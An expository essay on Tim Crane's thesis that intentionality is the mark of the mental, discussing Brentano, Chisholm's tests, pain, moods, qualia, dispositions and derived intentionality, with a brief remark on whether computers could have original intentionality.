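# Tim Crane's thesis that intentionality is the mark of the mental, and what it implies for machines

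## What Crane means by calling intentionality the mark of the mental

In the philosophy of mind, intentionality is the directedness of a mental state on something. A belief is about something, a fear is of something, and a wish is for something. The term does not refer to doing things on purpose. The philosopher Tim Crane holds that intentionality is the mark of the mental, the feature that makes a state mental. On his view, every mental state has it, and nothing without a mind does. Crane is Professor of Philosophy and a pro-rector at Central European University. He previously held the Knightbridge chair at Cambridge and taught for 19 years at University College London. His books include *The Mechanical Mind* (1995), *Elements of Mind* (2001) and *The Objects of Thought* (2013).

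The thesis comes from Franz Brentano (1838–1917), and most analytic philosophers of mind reject it, usually in a sentence or two. John Searle, for example, thought it obvious that some anxiety is about nothing at all. In *Intentionality as the mark of the mental*, Crane (1998) was puzzled that Brentano, and after him Edmund Husserl and Jean-Paul Sartre, could have believed the thesis if a moment's attention to one's own moods refutes it. He doubted that they were all bad at introspection and thought they more likely meant something different by "intentionality". He therefore asked what someone would have to believe about intentionality to think it the mark of the mental.

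### Brentano's claim of 1874

Brentano wanted to establish psychology as a science with its own subject matter, separate from physiology and philosophy, so he needed a criterion to distinguish mental phenomena from physical ones. In *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* he wrote that "every mental phenomenon includes something as an object within itself". For example, in judgement we affirm or deny something, in love we love something, and in desire we desire something. He called this feature "intentional inexistence", borrowing from the medieval scholastics, and thought that only mental phenomena had it.

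In *Brentano's concept of intentional inexistence*, Crane argues that "inexistence" means existence *in*. Many commentators have taken it to mean non-existence, and so thought Brentano's problem was how we can think about things that don't exist, such as unicorns. On Crane's reading, the act of hearing contains the sound heard, much as Aristotle held that the eye, in seeing something blue, takes on the blueness without the matter. Crane's evidence is that Brentano introduces the term in his 1874 text without distinguishing objects that exist from objects that do not, so Brentano can hardly have introduced it to deal with the ones that do not. Brentano also thought that science studies only appearances, such as colours, sounds and shapes, which are signs of a reality we never experience. On that view Paris is an appearance too, so thinking about Pegasus poses no special difficulty.

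Crane's *Brentano on intentionality* traces Brentano's later concern with the non-existent to an appendix of 1911. Brentano observed there that if one house is larger than another, both houses must exist, but when someone thinks about something, only the thinker must exist. He concluded that thinking only resembles a relation and might be called "quasi-relational". Husserl had already argued in 1901 that the god Jupiter, as an object of thought, is neither inside the mind nor outside it, since he does not exist at all. Crane agrees with Husserl and the later Brentano that the object of a thought need not exist. He keeps Brentano's 1874 slogan, that in every mental state something is given to the mind, but drops the theory that went with it.

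English-speaking philosophers learned of all this largely through Roderick Chisholm, who in the 1950s restated the thesis as a test for sentences. The test was whether a sentence is intensional, spelled with an s. A sentence has this logical feature if swapping two names for the same thing can change it from true to false, or if it can be true even when the thing named doesn't exist. W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson then presented Chisholm's version as Brentano's. Crane accepts that reports of mental states are often intensional, but he thinks this is only a symptom. Sentences about probability and causation can also be intensional without describing anything mental.

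Textor (2017) offers a more radical correction in *Brentano's Empiricism and the Philosophy of Intentionality*. He denies that Brentano was giving an analytic definition, which breaks a concept down into simpler ones that a reader can understand independently. Brentano did call the thesis a definition, but Textor thinks he meant only a form of words that helps a reader grasp the concept without taking it apart. Textor points out that the grammar of the 1874 passage is not enough for an analytic definition, because one could continue the list with "in digestion something is digested". He reads the thesis as advice on where to look when recalling one's own mental acts, like a wine taster's suggestion to notice the hay. Textor may well be right about Brentano, but Crane's thesis doesn't depend on this, since in 1998 Crane expressly set aside the question of what Brentano's own theory was. The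 digestion example does show, however, that Crane needs an account of directedness that rests on more than grammar.

### The "all" claim and the "only" claim

Crane's entry *Intentionality* in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) splits Brentano's thesis into two claims. The "all" claim, which Crane calls intentionalism, is that all mental states exhibit intentionality, and the "only" claim is that only mental states do. A philosopher can accept either one without the other. For example, someone who thinks that a plant turning towards the light has a primitive kind of intentionality rejects the "only" claim, but may still believe that every mental state is directed on something. It is also possible to keep the "only" claim and reject the "all" claim, by holding that pain is a mental state directed on nothing. The "only" claim is the one that would let us infer that something has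 a mind from the fact that it has intentionality. Crane remarks that if we could establish that computers had intentionality of their own, and not merely intentionality derived from the people who interpret them, it would be natural to say that a computer had a mind.

Crane has not always defended both halves of the thesis. The 1998 paper argues for both, though it takes the "all" claim in a weak form, on which every mental state is intentional but may also have non-intentional properties. *Elements of Mind* argues only for the "all" claim. The philosopher Alberto Voltolini, who rejects both versions of the thesis, calls the book's version "watered down" because it makes intentionality necessary for being mental but not sufficient. That description fits what the book defends but not Crane's own view, since he says in a parenthesis in *Summary of Elements of Mind* that he also believes the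 converse of the "all" claim.

Crane also rewords the "only" claim, replacing "physical" with "non-mental". Brentano had written that no physical phenomenon shows anything like intentionality, and Daniel Dennett took the thesis to mean that there is an unbridgeable gulf between the mental and the physical. If physicalism is true, and physics and the other physical sciences are the final authority on what exists, then minds are physical things and some physical things have intentionality, but it would still be true that no non-mental thing has it. Crane is sceptical of physicalism, but his version of the thesis does not depend on that scepticism.

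### Object, mode and content

Crane describes every intentional state in terms of its object, mode and content. He explains the three most clearly in *Introduction* (Crane 2007), which he wrote for a German collection of his papers.

The intentional object is whatever the state is directed on. Crane uses "object" broadly, to cover material things, properties, facts and states of affairs. The intentional mode is the way the state is directed on its object. Wanting to go to Vienna, disliking Vienna and contemplating Vienna can all have the same object, the city, but differ in mode.

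Two states can have the same object and mode but still differ. A person who does not know that "Bécs" is the Hungarian name for Vienna may believe that the Danube flows through Vienna without believing that it flows through Bécs. Both are beliefs about the same city, but they present it under different aspects, which Crane calls a difference in intentional content. Following Searle, he uses the term "aspectual shape" for the fact that a state always presents its object in some particular way. Every state that has an object therefore has a content too.

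If I think about Vienna, the intentional object of my thought is a real city, but if I think about Eldorado, the intentional object does not exist. Crane reasons that because every entity exists and some intentional objects do not, an intentional object cannot be a kind of entity. The term "intentional object" works rather like "what she is looking for", which may be her keys, a parking space or the fountain of youth, but the phrase does not name a kind of thing. This lets Crane avoid positing either Brentano's immanent objects or beings that lack existence.

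Crane holds that we can think about things that do not exist. But a relation needs both of its terms to exist, so intentional states cannot in general be relations to their objects, even though they look like relations. This leaves the problem of explaining how a thought can be about something that does not exist. Crane calls this the hardest problem of intentionality, and in the *Introduction* he takes it for granted that such thoughts occur.

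Crane also disagrees with much recent philosophy about content. Many philosophers model intentionality on the propositional attitudes, states such as believing that it will rain, whose content is true or false. Crane accepts that such states exist but denies that they are the only intentional ones. Someone asked to think of a number between one and ten might think of seven, which is neither true nor false (an example Crane takes from Victor Caston). Love and hate can likewise have a person or thing as their object, rather than a proposition. This view has a precedent in Brentano, whose theory of judgement did not use propositions: to judge that it is raining is to acknowledge the existence of rain. The notion of a propositional attitude only entered philosophy with Bertrand Russell in 1904, thirty years after Brentano's book. The claim that all mental states are intentional depends on some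 content being non-propositional. A pain in the ankle is not true or false, so if all content were propositional, intentionalism would fail.

Crane anticipated the objection that he had saved the thesis by stretching the word "intentionality". He replied that he keeps two features other philosophers already treat as central: the appearance of a relation between a subject and an object, and aspectual shape. Anyone who denies that pains or moods have these features disagrees with him about pains and moods, not about the meaning of a word. His reply seems right for the claim that all mental phenomena are intentional. But the two features proved too loose for the claim that only mental phenomena are intentional, since a critic could find something like them in a magnet. In *Reply to Nes*, Crane (2008) conceded that he should have introduced intentionality as representation from the start and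 treated directedness and aspectual shape as features of representation.

### Why look for a mark at all

Philosophers could do without a mark of the mental and accept that the things we call "mental" have nothing distinctive in common. Crane thinks a common picture of the mind leads to this view. On that picture, which he finds in Colin McGinn among others, there are intentional states such as beliefs, which need not be conscious, and conscious states such as pains, whose felt character has nothing to do with any intentionality they may have. This leaves it unclear why both are called mental. Richard Rorty answered that pains and beliefs seem to share nothing "except our refusal to call them 'physical'". Kathleen Wilkes doubted that a category that groups pains with thoughts about mathematics could pick out a natural kind.

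Crane takes these complaints as a reason to reject the picture. He argues that if pains are directed, as beliefs are, then the mental is a unified category. Rorty could accept this conditional and conclude instead that the mental has no unity and therefore no mark. But Tartaglia's *Marks of the Mental* offers independent evidence that the two kinds of property are connected. Suppose someone has a yellowish-orange after-image. If what they seem to see changes to red, what the experience is like must also change, and vice versa. Tartaglia adds that if "mental" were only short for "intentional or conscious or both", we would have no better reason to have that word than to have one for people's height and conscious states taken together.

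Crane raised a difficulty for his own view in a 1998 footnote. The weak form of the "all" claim allows mental states to have qualia, felt properties that are not directed on anything. One can then ask what unites qualia with intentionality, so Rorty's complaint applies to the weak form too. The demand for unity thus favours the strong form of intentionalism, which excludes qualia, even though the weak form is easier to defend.

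The main alternative to intentionality as the mark of the mental is consciousness. Galen Strawson wrote that "the only distinctively mental phenomena are the phenomena of conscious experience", and Searle held a related view. Crane objects that many mental states are unconscious, which almost everyone accepts. For example, someone who believes that Vienna is in Austria still believes it while asleep. The objection is even stronger on Crane's own account of belief, since he argues in *Elements of Mind* that beliefs are never conscious, although we can become conscious of what we believe.

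Searle had an answer, however, which he called the Connection Principle. He argued that an unconscious belief has aspectual shape but neurons as such have none, so the belief must owe its aspectual shape to its capacity to produce conscious states. On this view, unconscious states count as mental because of their link to consciousness. Strawson was willing to go further and deny that unconscious brain states have mental content at all, any more than the pits in a CD have musical content in themselves. Crane's remark that the defenders of consciousness face "an uphill struggle" puts the burden of proof on them, but it does not refute Searle's version, which he designed to accommodate unconscious belief.

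Drawing on Rorty, Tartaglia says that a mark of the mental must not only survive counterexamples but also explain how people came to group mental states together and contrast them with the physical. He argues that intentionality cannot have been the reason if nobody could tell that pain was intentional until philosophers in the 1960s developed a theory that it was. If intentionality had been the criterion, people might have overlooked it in a few cases and classed some moods as physical, which he finds absurd. He proposes introspectibility instead, because we know our thoughts and pains in a way we know nothing else, and this would naturally have set them apart from physical things.

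One may doubt that a mark has to meet this demand, since people sorted gold from other metals by its colour and weight long before anyone had heard of atomic number. But atomic number explains the colour and weight, and a defender of Crane needs a comparable explanation. The 1998 paper begins to give one. Crane says there that we already grasp what a mind is when we say that a creature has a point of view on the world, and he regards intentionality as part of spelling out that idea. He treats intentionality as a phenomenological notion, one that concerns how things seem to the subject. If he is right, people who grouped pains with beliefs were responding to directedness without having a word for it. This is hardest to believe of pain and anxiety, in which many careful observers have looked for directedness and reported none.

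## Whether every mental state is directed on something: pain, moods and qualia

Pain is the usual reason for rejecting the claim that all mental states are intentional. Someone looking at a tree can distinguish the experience from the tree, but someone with a sore ankle does not seem to distinguish the pain from something the pain is *of*. Colin McGinn concluded that bodily sensations have no intentional object in the way perceptual experiences do. Crane agrees that it sounds silly to ask what a pain is about, but he thinks this shows only that "about" and "of" are poor ways of explaining intentionality. Many other bodily sensations are of something even by McGinn's test, such as sensations of warmth, cold, pressure and tiredness. Crane wants a single account that covers both these and pain.

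### Pain as awareness of the body

Brentano's answer was that the pain is the object, and being in pain is the mental act directed on it. This has some plausibility, because we do sometimes seem to separate a pain from our awareness of it. If a pain wakes someone from a dreamless sleep, for example, it must have existed before the sleeper was conscious of anything. Crane replies that a non-conscious event in the brain could instead have woken the sleeper and then given rise to pain. We can also have a pain without attending to it, but such a pain may still be in the background of consciousness. So he sees no need for inner mental objects in describing how pain seems.

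Crane instead adopts a perceptual account, which he takes from David Armstrong and Michael Martin. On this account, a bodily sensation is a way of being aware of one's own body. The main evidence is where sensations seem to be located. An ache in the hand feels as if it is in the hand, not in the mind. Someone who thinks sensations are inner objects can accept this. But nobody can concentrate on an ache without concentrating on the part of the body that aches, and Crane argues that only the perceptual account explains why. If the ache were a separate mental item, it should be possible to attend to it and ignore the hand.

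Phantom limb pain is an apparent counterexample to this view, because an amputee can feel pain in a foot that no longer exists. Crane points out that amputees feel their body extending further than it does, not a pain in mid-air some inches from the stump. The foot is then an intentional object that does not exist, like Eldorado. The pain is real and only its location is illusory, much as a ventriloquist's voice is real but seems to come from somewhere else.

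A critic might say that a pain is a mere feeling, accompanied by a belief about where it is. Crane (2003), in *The Intentional Structure of Consciousness*, answers that felt location, unlike belief, does not change in response to evidence. Someone convinced by physicalist arguments that pains are brain states will believe that the pain is in the brain, but it will still feel to be in the leg. Voltolini, in *The Mark of the Mental* (2013), gives a better version of the objection that does not rely on belief. A straight oar in water looks bent even to someone who knows it is straight, and a pain might likewise appear to be in the leg without being directed on the leg. But then something must appear to the sufferer to have this location. If it is not the leg, the obvious candidate is the pain, which brings back Brentano's inner object.

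An ankle pain shows how Crane applies his three terms. The object is whatever one would name in reply to "what hurts?", here the ankle. The content is the ankle as the pain presents it, which leaves out its tendons and bones. Similarly, someone with a pain in the liver may be able to place it only as "over here", without knowing that they have a liver. The mode is feeling, or more exactly hurting. English makes it easy to think of a pain as an item in the ankle, so Crane suggests saying that someone "pains his ankle", to show that pain is a relation between a person and the ankle. Hurting is not a property of the ankle alone, though it sounds like one, because an ankle cannot hurt without hurting someone.

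The same account deals with a puzzle that Crane takes from Ned Block. If a pain is in my hand and my hand is in my trousers, it doesn't follow that the pain is in my trousers. Voltolini reports Crane's solution, which is that "in" changes its meaning between the premises. My hand is literally inside my trousers, but saying that the pain is in my hand means that my hand is the part of my body the pain is directed on.

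Crane's shortest argument that pains have some intentionality is in his Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. A person could have two pains that felt exactly the same except that one felt to be in the right hand and the other in the left. The pains would differ in what they are directed on, so pains have some intentionality. This seems correct, but what the two pains have in common might still be a feel that is directed on nothing.

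Voltolini thinks that even this much intentionality is an illusion. He imagines laser beams that meet at a point in the air and send a single beam from there into someone's brain, so that the person feels pain at that point, where they have no body part, real or phantom. Crane had said that we can hardly make sense of a pain ten inches outside one's left shoulder. Voltolini's story describes how such a pain could be caused, but it does not show that the person would feel it in empty air. They might instead feel, as an amputee does, that their body extended to that point.

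He also appeals to pains that migrate, for example from the left big toe to the left index finger. Crane holds that a pain's object partly determines which pain it is, so he seems forced to say that a new pain begins in the finger, even though one pain moved. Crane could reply that a pain lasting several minutes is a process whose object can change, as a single unbroken look can pass from one ship to another. He would then have to loosen the tie between a pain and its object, but the pain would still have an object at every moment.

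### Does pain represent damage?

Michael Tye also believes that pain is intentional, but he holds that a pain represents damage or disturbance in the body. In 1998 Crane considered this compatible with his own view, because a pain may have several levels of content. But Crane rejects using damage to explain how pain feels. In his summary of *Elements of Mind*, he observes that a headache need not suggest to the person who has it that anything is damaged.

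Tye answers that the sufferer needs no concept of damage, because the content of pain is nonconceptual. Crane replies that "nonconceptual content" has two uses and that Tye needs both. Psychologists attribute such content to stages of processing in the brain that the subject knows nothing about. If pain represents damage only in this way, the representation cannot explain a conscious feeling. Philosophers also attribute nonconceptual content to conscious experience, for example when someone sees a shade of colour for which they have no concept. But that person is aware of the shade, so on this reading someone with a headache would have to be aware of damage, which was the original difficulty.

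Tye could accept this and say that hurting is how damage appears to someone who does not recognise it as damage. Crane would still object that Tye explains every difference in feeling by what the state represents. For Tye, a pain represents damage and a tickle represents a mild disturbance, but the mode is the same in both. Crane thinks that pains and tickles are also different ways of feeling a part of the body. In *Intentionalism and Pain*, Bain (2003) defends the opposing view that representational content alone makes up the way a pain feels.

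### Anxiety about nothing in particular

Searle's counterexample is a person who is anxious but can't say what about. Crane replies that people are not always the best authorities on the contents of their own minds, so the anxiety may still have an object. He also rejects the suggestion that the anxiety is about its unknown cause, because an emotion's cause and object can differ. A childhood encounter with one dog may have caused a person's fear of dogs, but when another dog frightens them now, the first dog is not what they fear. A drug may make someone hate a person, but the drug is not what they hate. An emotion can also be about something in the future, which can't have caused it.

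If Searle finds undirected anxiety obvious and Crane does not, neither can get any further by saying so. Crane therefore asks what makes a state anxiety in the first place, and argues that Searle cannot give a believable answer:

1. Directed and undirected anxiety must have something in common that makes both of them anxiety.
2. Searle appeals to what is obvious to the anxious person, so that person must be able to notice the common feature.
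3. If some anxiety is directed on nothing, the common feature cannot be directed on anything either. A noticeable mental feature that is directed on nothing is a quale.
4. No quale has an intrinsic connection with any particular kind of mental state. Sydney Shoemaker and most other defenders of qualia accept, for instance, that green things might look to one person the way red things look to another.
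5. The feel of anxiety therefore belongs to anxiety only by accident, and contentment could have felt to someone exactly as anxiety feels to us.

Crane finds the conclusion very hard to believe, as most readers probably will. He also considers whether Searle could define anxiety by its effects, such as fussing over trivial details. He objects that these effects are themselves directed on things, so they cannot define a state directed on nothing.

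A defender of qualia has the best chance of resisting the argument at its fourth step. That step is plausible for colours, but the feel of anxiety may be unpleasant in itself. If so, it could not be the feel of contentment, even if it pointed to nothing beyond itself. One could also classify emotions by their feel, so that anything that felt like anxiety would be anxiety, whatever its effects, and contentment could not feel that way. Crane's remark about effects is not decisive, since tiredness makes people careless about details without being about those details. Still, the argument does show that a believer in undirected anxiety has to say more about qualia than Searle did.

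Crane's alternative comes from Sartre, who wrote that "emotion is a specific manner of apprehending the world". Anxiety can be for someone else or for oneself, and since Searle's cases are not the first kind, Crane takes them to be the second, in which the world seems a potentially disturbing place. To a depressed person the world seems colourless and nothing seems worth doing, and part of recovering is finding things significant again. The same world can appear threatening in one mood and bleak in another, so moods have an aspectual shape as well as an object.

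Bordini (2017), in *Not in the Mood for Intentionalism*, replies that moods don't seem to involve the world. A gloomy person is gloomy whatever they encounter, and we can describe the gloom well enough without mentioning anything outside it. He also argues that if every mood were plainly directed on the world, it would be hard to explain why anyone thought moods a problem for intentionalism. But if some moods are not, he argues, an account on which all moods represent the world as being a certain way cannot explain how these moods feel different from the rest.

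The dilemma does little to weaken Crane's position. He can explain that people thought there was a problem because they asked what the mood was about, as one might ask of a belief. He can also explain a difference in feel by appealing to an experience's mode as well as its content, whereas Bordini defines intentionalism as the view that the phenomenal character of an experience (what it is like to have it) is the same thing as its content. But Bordini's description of gloom does not depend on the dilemma, and Crane can answer it only with a competing description.

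Angela Mendelovici has tried to show how intentionalists can accept that description. On her view, an undirected mood represents an affective property, such as the fearfulness that a frightened person finds in a dog, without representing anything as having it. Crane could in principle adopt this view, since he counts properties among intentional objects. Bordini considers it the best option for an intentionalist but finds it poorly motivated. When someone fears a dog, the fearfulness seems to belong to the dog, which is a reason to think that the fear represents that property. In an undirected mood, the property seems to belong only to the experience, so that reason no longer applies.

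Voltolini objects to the Sartrean account on other grounds. He thinks a state is intentional only if its object might not exist and its subject might fail to recognise that object when it appears in another way. He can't see how anyone could be depressed about a non-existent world, or fail to recognise the world as the one their depression presents. These conditions seem too strict, because a thought about oneself is intentional even though its object must exist. Crane claimed only that *some* intentional objects do not exist and that every intentional object appears in some way, as the world does when it seems bleak.

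Crane made only modest claims for his treatment of moods. In 2006 he said that his 1998 paper showed only that sensations and emotions do not easily refute intentionalism. In his 2004 summary of *Elements of Mind*, he wrote that he did not yet have a developed view of emotions and moods. According to Voltolini, Crane's article *Intentionalism* (2009) treats moods as complex states, which we should first analyse into simpler ones and then show to be intentional. Others have stayed closer to Sartre. Mitchell's *The Intentionality and Intelligibility of Moods* (2018) argues that a mood presents the subject's total environment in a particular evaluative light.

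### How Crane came to reject qualia

Qualia are by definition not intentional, so it is a mistake to read Crane as saying that they are. He has to decide whether any qualia exist, and he changed his mind about this.

The 1998 paper leaves the matter open. It defends only weak intentionalism, which allows mental states to have qualia. Crane's reason for starting there was that a mental state with no intentionality at all would refute the weak thesis and the strong one together. This is what Voltolini believes he has found in moods and pains, which in his view have only qualitative features. (Voltolini uses "weak intentionalism" for a different claim, that experiences cannot differ in feel without differing in their intentional properties. Crane's weak thesis allows them to.)

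Crane's Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry of the same year goes further and accepts that such properties exist. Its example is the naggingness of a toothache, which seems both wholly non-intentional and essential to the pain. Pains would then be directed on parts of the body, but this directedness would be only part of their nature.

In *The Intentional Structure of Consciousness*, written in 1998–9, Crane rejects weak intentionalism. He returns to the example of two similar pains, now one in each ankle. A weak intentionalist says that they feel alike because they share a quale and feel different because they involve different ankles. Crane asks what the quale is a property of. It cannot be a property of the ankle, because then it could occur without any intentional state, and weak intentionalism would no longer differ from the view that some mental states are pure qualia. So it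 has to be a property of the state of being in pain. But to a person in pain, the hurting seems to be in the ankle, and they do not also notice a separate feature of their own awareness. To make sense of the quale, we would have to separate it in thought from the awareness of the ankle, and Crane thinks this again requires that a quale could occur alone.

That last step is questionable, because we can distinguish the pitch of a note from its loudness even though no note has one without the other. The observation that the hurting seems to be in the ankle is more persuasive and does not depend on that step.

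Crane replaces qualia with the intentional mode. Seeing an aeroplane overhead and hearing it are different experiences of the same object, partly because seeing and hearing are different modes. Two ankle pains can feel alike because they share a mode, and different because they have different objects. In *Elements of Mind*, Crane takes the same approach to perception, denying that there are any qualia and explaining phenomenal character by mode and content. The 2009 article defends the general principle that a state's entire intentional nature, not just its content, determines its conscious character.

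Under this strong thesis, Crane no longer has to explain what unites qualia with intentionality. He credited Paul Boghossian and others with raising this difficulty at a 1997 meeting of the Royal Institute of Philosophy.

Modes may seem to be just qualia under another name. The nagging quality of a toothache is not part of the tooth, so Crane presumably has to treat nagging and throbbing as different ways a tooth can hurt. Jerry Levinson objected that this posits more modes than necessary, and Crane answered that a believer in qualia needs just as many qualia. The answer is fair, but it makes the two theories look more alike. They still differ in that hurting requires something that hurts and someone whom it hurts, while a quale is directed on nothing.

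Crane also needs the mode to affect how an experience feels. Philosophers cite pairs of contrasting experiences as evidence that it does, but Mitchell argues in *Another Look at Mode Intentionalism* that we can interpret these pairs without supposing that modes show up in experience.

In 2016, Crane conceded in *Aspects of Psychologism* that his account takes consciousness for granted, and added that defenders of qualia do the same when they posit properties that are conscious by nature. He also denied that we can identify the felt properties of an experience independently of what it represents. Colours, for example, seem to be on the surfaces of things, so to describe how a colour seems is to describe what the experience represents. This argument is convincing for colour and fairly convincing for an ache in the hand, but much less convincing for gloom, which does not seem to be on the surface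 of anything.

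## Whether only minds have intentionality: magnets, plants and books

A single thing that has intentionality but no mind would refute Crane's claim that only minds have intentionality. Brains would not refute it, even if minds are nothing but brains, because the claim is that nothing non-mental has intentionality, not that nothing physical does. Better candidates are magnets, plants that turn towards the light, and books. Whether any of these is a counterexample depends on how we tell that something has intentionality.

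### Chisholm's tests for sentences

Chisholm looked for the answer in the logic of sentences. Place (1996), in *Intentionality as the Mark of the Dispositional*, quotes the three definitions Chisholm gave in his 1957 book *Perceiving*. Each amounts to a test:

1. **Existence.** "Anna is thinking about the Loch Ness monster" does not imply that the monster exists or that it doesn't, and neither does the denial of the sentence. "Anna is riding the Loch Ness monster" fails the test, because it implies that there is a monster to ride.
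2. **Truth.** "Anna believes that it is raining" contains the clause "it is raining", but neither the sentence nor its denial implies that the clause is true or that it is false.
3. **Substitution.** The Morning Star and the Evening Star are both the planet Venus. Yet "Anna knows that the Morning Star is a planet" does not imply that Anna knows that the Evening Star is a planet.

Chisholm needed the substitution test for verbs such as "know" and "see". Sentences with these verbs fail the other two tests, because people can know only what is true and see only what exists.

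A sentence that passes any of the tests counts as intentional, and many sentences that have nothing to do with minds pass at least one. "It will probably rain tomorrow" passes the truth test. Modal sentences, which say what is possible or necessary, can pass the substitution test. For example, eight is necessarily greater than seven, and there are eight planets, but it isn't necessary that there are more than seven planets. Causal explanations can pass the substitution test too. A bridge may have collapsed because the heaviest lorry in the county drove over it. If that lorry is also the mayor's favourite, it still seems false that the bridge collapsed because the mayor's favourite lorry drove over it.

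The tests also miss some sentences about minds. Place points out that "watch", "look at" and "listen to" pass none of the tests. Crane adds that we can often choose whether to report a mental state in an intensional way. We can truly say that Oedipus wanted to marry his mother, although he would never have put it like that. According to Crane, a report is intensional when it is meant to capture how the subject represents the world, and not every report is meant to do this.

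Some philosophers inferred from the non-mental cases that intentionality is not the mark of the mental. Others went further and said that intentionality poses no special problem, since things as ordinary as probability have it too. Crane rejects the linguistic criterion because he treats these features of sentences only as guides to intentionality. He admits that rejecting a criterion merely because it counts non-mental things as intentional would be circular unless we already had some grasp of what a mind is, but he thinks we do. This seems a fair answer to an argument about sentences, but it helps less if the things themselves, however we describe them, are directed in the way that thoughts are.

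### The ball and the metal pretzel

Dispositions look like the best case of this. A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. A fragile glass has a disposition to break, even if it never does. In *Intentionality and the non-psychological*, Martin and Pfeifer (1986) argue that then-recent accounts of intentionality fail to distinguish it from the dispositions of inorganic objects. They call the result "a quick road to panpsychism", the view that everything has a mind, and conclude that philosophers need a better account.

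Martin and Pfeifer's case covers five supposed marks of intentionality. Three are Chisholm's, the fourth is Searle's notion of directedness, and the fifth is an indeterminacy that Elizabeth Anscombe noticed in intentions. Someone may intend to put a book on a table without intending to put it in any particular spot, though it will end up in one. The glass seems to match this too, since it is disposed to break but not into any particular set of pieces. The idea is older than their article. Place (1999), in *Vagueness as a mark of dispositional intentionality*, credits John Burnheim with an unpublished paper claiming that physical dispositions have all three of the marks Anscombe listed.

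Place accepted much of this but drew a different conclusion. He argued that if "intentionality" is a technical term defined by the philosophers' criteria, then Brentano was wrong, and intentionality is the mark of the dispositional. On his view, directedness, indeterminacy and the possible non-existence of the object distinguish dispositions, whether mental or physical, from other states. He made an exception for the substitution test, which he thought no plausible non-psychological example could pass. He believed that a sentence passes it because it quotes what someone has said or might be expected to say. In *Intentionality and the physical*, Mumford (1999) objects that talk of physical intentionality still suggests panpsychism. He argues that a functionalist account of dispositions has the same advantages without that danger.

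In 2008 Anders Nes used the point against Crane, who had explained intentionality by two features, directedness and aspectual shape. Nes described a ball that is disposed to attract a metal pretzel. It can have this disposition even if there are no metal pretzels. Suppose nobody has a passion for shrimp-flavoured ice cream either. Then "metal pretzel" and "passion for shrimp-flavoured ice cream" apply to the same things, namely none, but the ball is not disposed to attract a passion. So the disposition seems to be directed at something that does not exist, and under one aspect but not another.

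Crane could have strengthened his two features, for example by requiring that swapping two expressions can make a difference even when they necessarily apply to the same things. Nes argued that dispositions still meet some of these stricter requirements, and that it is hard to see how sensations could meet any that are strict enough to exclude dispositions. Defending the claim that only mental phenomena are intentional in this way would therefore make it harder to defend the claim that all of them are.

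Crane agreed that he could not declare dispositions non-intentional on the ground that they are not mental, because the "only" claim would then follow trivially from the definition of intentionality. He answered that dispositions, unlike intentional states, do not represent. Solubility, for example, does not represent dissolving. Causal theories of representation do not help Nes, because on those theories an effect carries information about its cause, whereas a disposition's manifestations are among its effects. Pains can still count as intentional, because it is at least coherent to say that a pain represents a part of the body as having a certain quality. This exchange led Crane to concede that he should have started from representation.

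The same answer covers plants. A shoot that bends towards a window has a disposition to grow towards light, but nothing in the bending obviously represents the light. Oreffo's Oxford thesis, *Mentality as Nonderivative Intentionality* (2019), similarly holds that growth can be directed towards the sun, as falling is directed towards the centre of the earth, without being about anything. Oreffo therefore defines intentionality by pointing to samples, as whatever property of perceptual experiences and of states like belief disposes us to describe them as "of", "about" or "directed upon" things. This does not make it true by definition that only minds have intentionality, since other things might turn out to share the property, but it gives us little to say to someone who thinks that a plant does.

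### What representation adds

Crane did not say in his reply what representation is, and Voltolini (2020), in *Why the Mark of the Dispositional is not the Mark of the Intentional*, doubts that Crane can say anything useful about it. If "representing" means being about something, then it is another word for intentionality and cannot be a further condition on it. If it means having a physical vehicle in the brain that carries content, then Crane has built one theory of thought, the representational theory of mind, into the definition. Someone could reject that theory and still agree that thoughts are directed and have aspectual shape. Voltolini also thinks that Crane's idea of a point of view is either aspectual shape again or a feature of conscious experience, which unconscious thoughts lack.

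He believes Crane never needed the addition. On his reading, directedness means that a thought has an object which may or may not exist, not that it may have no object. When Sean thinks of the Loch Ness monster, he is thinking about something, Nessie, that does not exist. But there is no particular metal pretzel, even a non-existent one, that the ball is disposed to attract. If we imagine two possible situations, each with a metal pretzel for the ball to attract, nothing settles whether it is the same pretzel in both.

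Voltolini treats aspectual shape similarly. Oedipus desires Jocasta but not Mummy, because for him these are two objects, which he later discovers to be one. With dispositions, it is indeterminate whether there are two objects or one.

But a desire can be just as unspecific as a disposition. If I want a metal pretzel and any will do, I don't want a particular pretzel. Voltolini could answer that the object of a state is whatever its subject takes, or feels, the state to be about, and that I take my desire to be about a pretzel, while the ball doesn't take its disposition to be about anything. But this answer excludes the ball by appealing to the subject's perspective, rather than to the contrast between a non-existent object and no object. That brings back the difficulty about unconscious thoughts that Voltolini raised for Crane. It also comes close to making the "only" claim trivial, since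 only something with a mind can take a state to be about anything.

Andrea Raimondi also criticized Crane on this point, arguing in 2022 that no representational account of intentionality meets Nes's challenge. Raimondi distinguishes two notions of representation, which give two versions of Crane's account, and argues that neither version meets the challenge.

Representations can be wrong, and this seems to be an important difference between them and dispositions. A map can put a river in the wrong place, but a lump of salt that fails to dissolve has not made a mistake. Crane can't use this difference as a general definition of representation, because he holds that some intentional states, such as thinking of the number seven, are neither true nor false. He could say instead that representation is a basic notion which we recognise without a definition. That would be enough to resist the example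 of the ball, because hardly anyone thinks that a magnet represents what it attracts. It would not persuade a philosopher who, like Martin and Pfeifer on Voltolini's reading, is prepared to say that dispositions do represent.

If intentionality is explained as representation, the claim that only mental states have it is at least not true by definition. At first sight it seems false, because maps, portraits and sentences also represent things.

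### Books and borrowed meaning

A book about Vienna contains sentences that are about Vienna, but it has no mind. In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Crane gives what he calls the natural reply, that the sentences mean something only because people write and read them. The sentences have derived intentionality, while the thoughts of the writer and the reader have original intentionality, a distinction Crane takes from John Haugeland. The claim that only minds have intentionality then becomes the claim that only minds have *original* intentionality.

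Crane thinks the narrower claim may again seem true by definition, because original intentionality is so close to the notion of having a mind. If we found something with original intentionality, it is hard to see how we could still ask whether it had a mind. He allows one exception, that intentionality might rest on non-mental causal patterns in nature.

Oreffo shows how to avoid this by defining a representation as derivative if it represents at least partly because some other representation does. This definition does not mention minds, so whether every non-derivative representation is mental is a substantive question. Oreffo goes through the rival cases and argues that all non-derivative representations are mental. Oreffo defends the resulting mark of the mental, that all and only mental phenomena have non-derivative intentionality.

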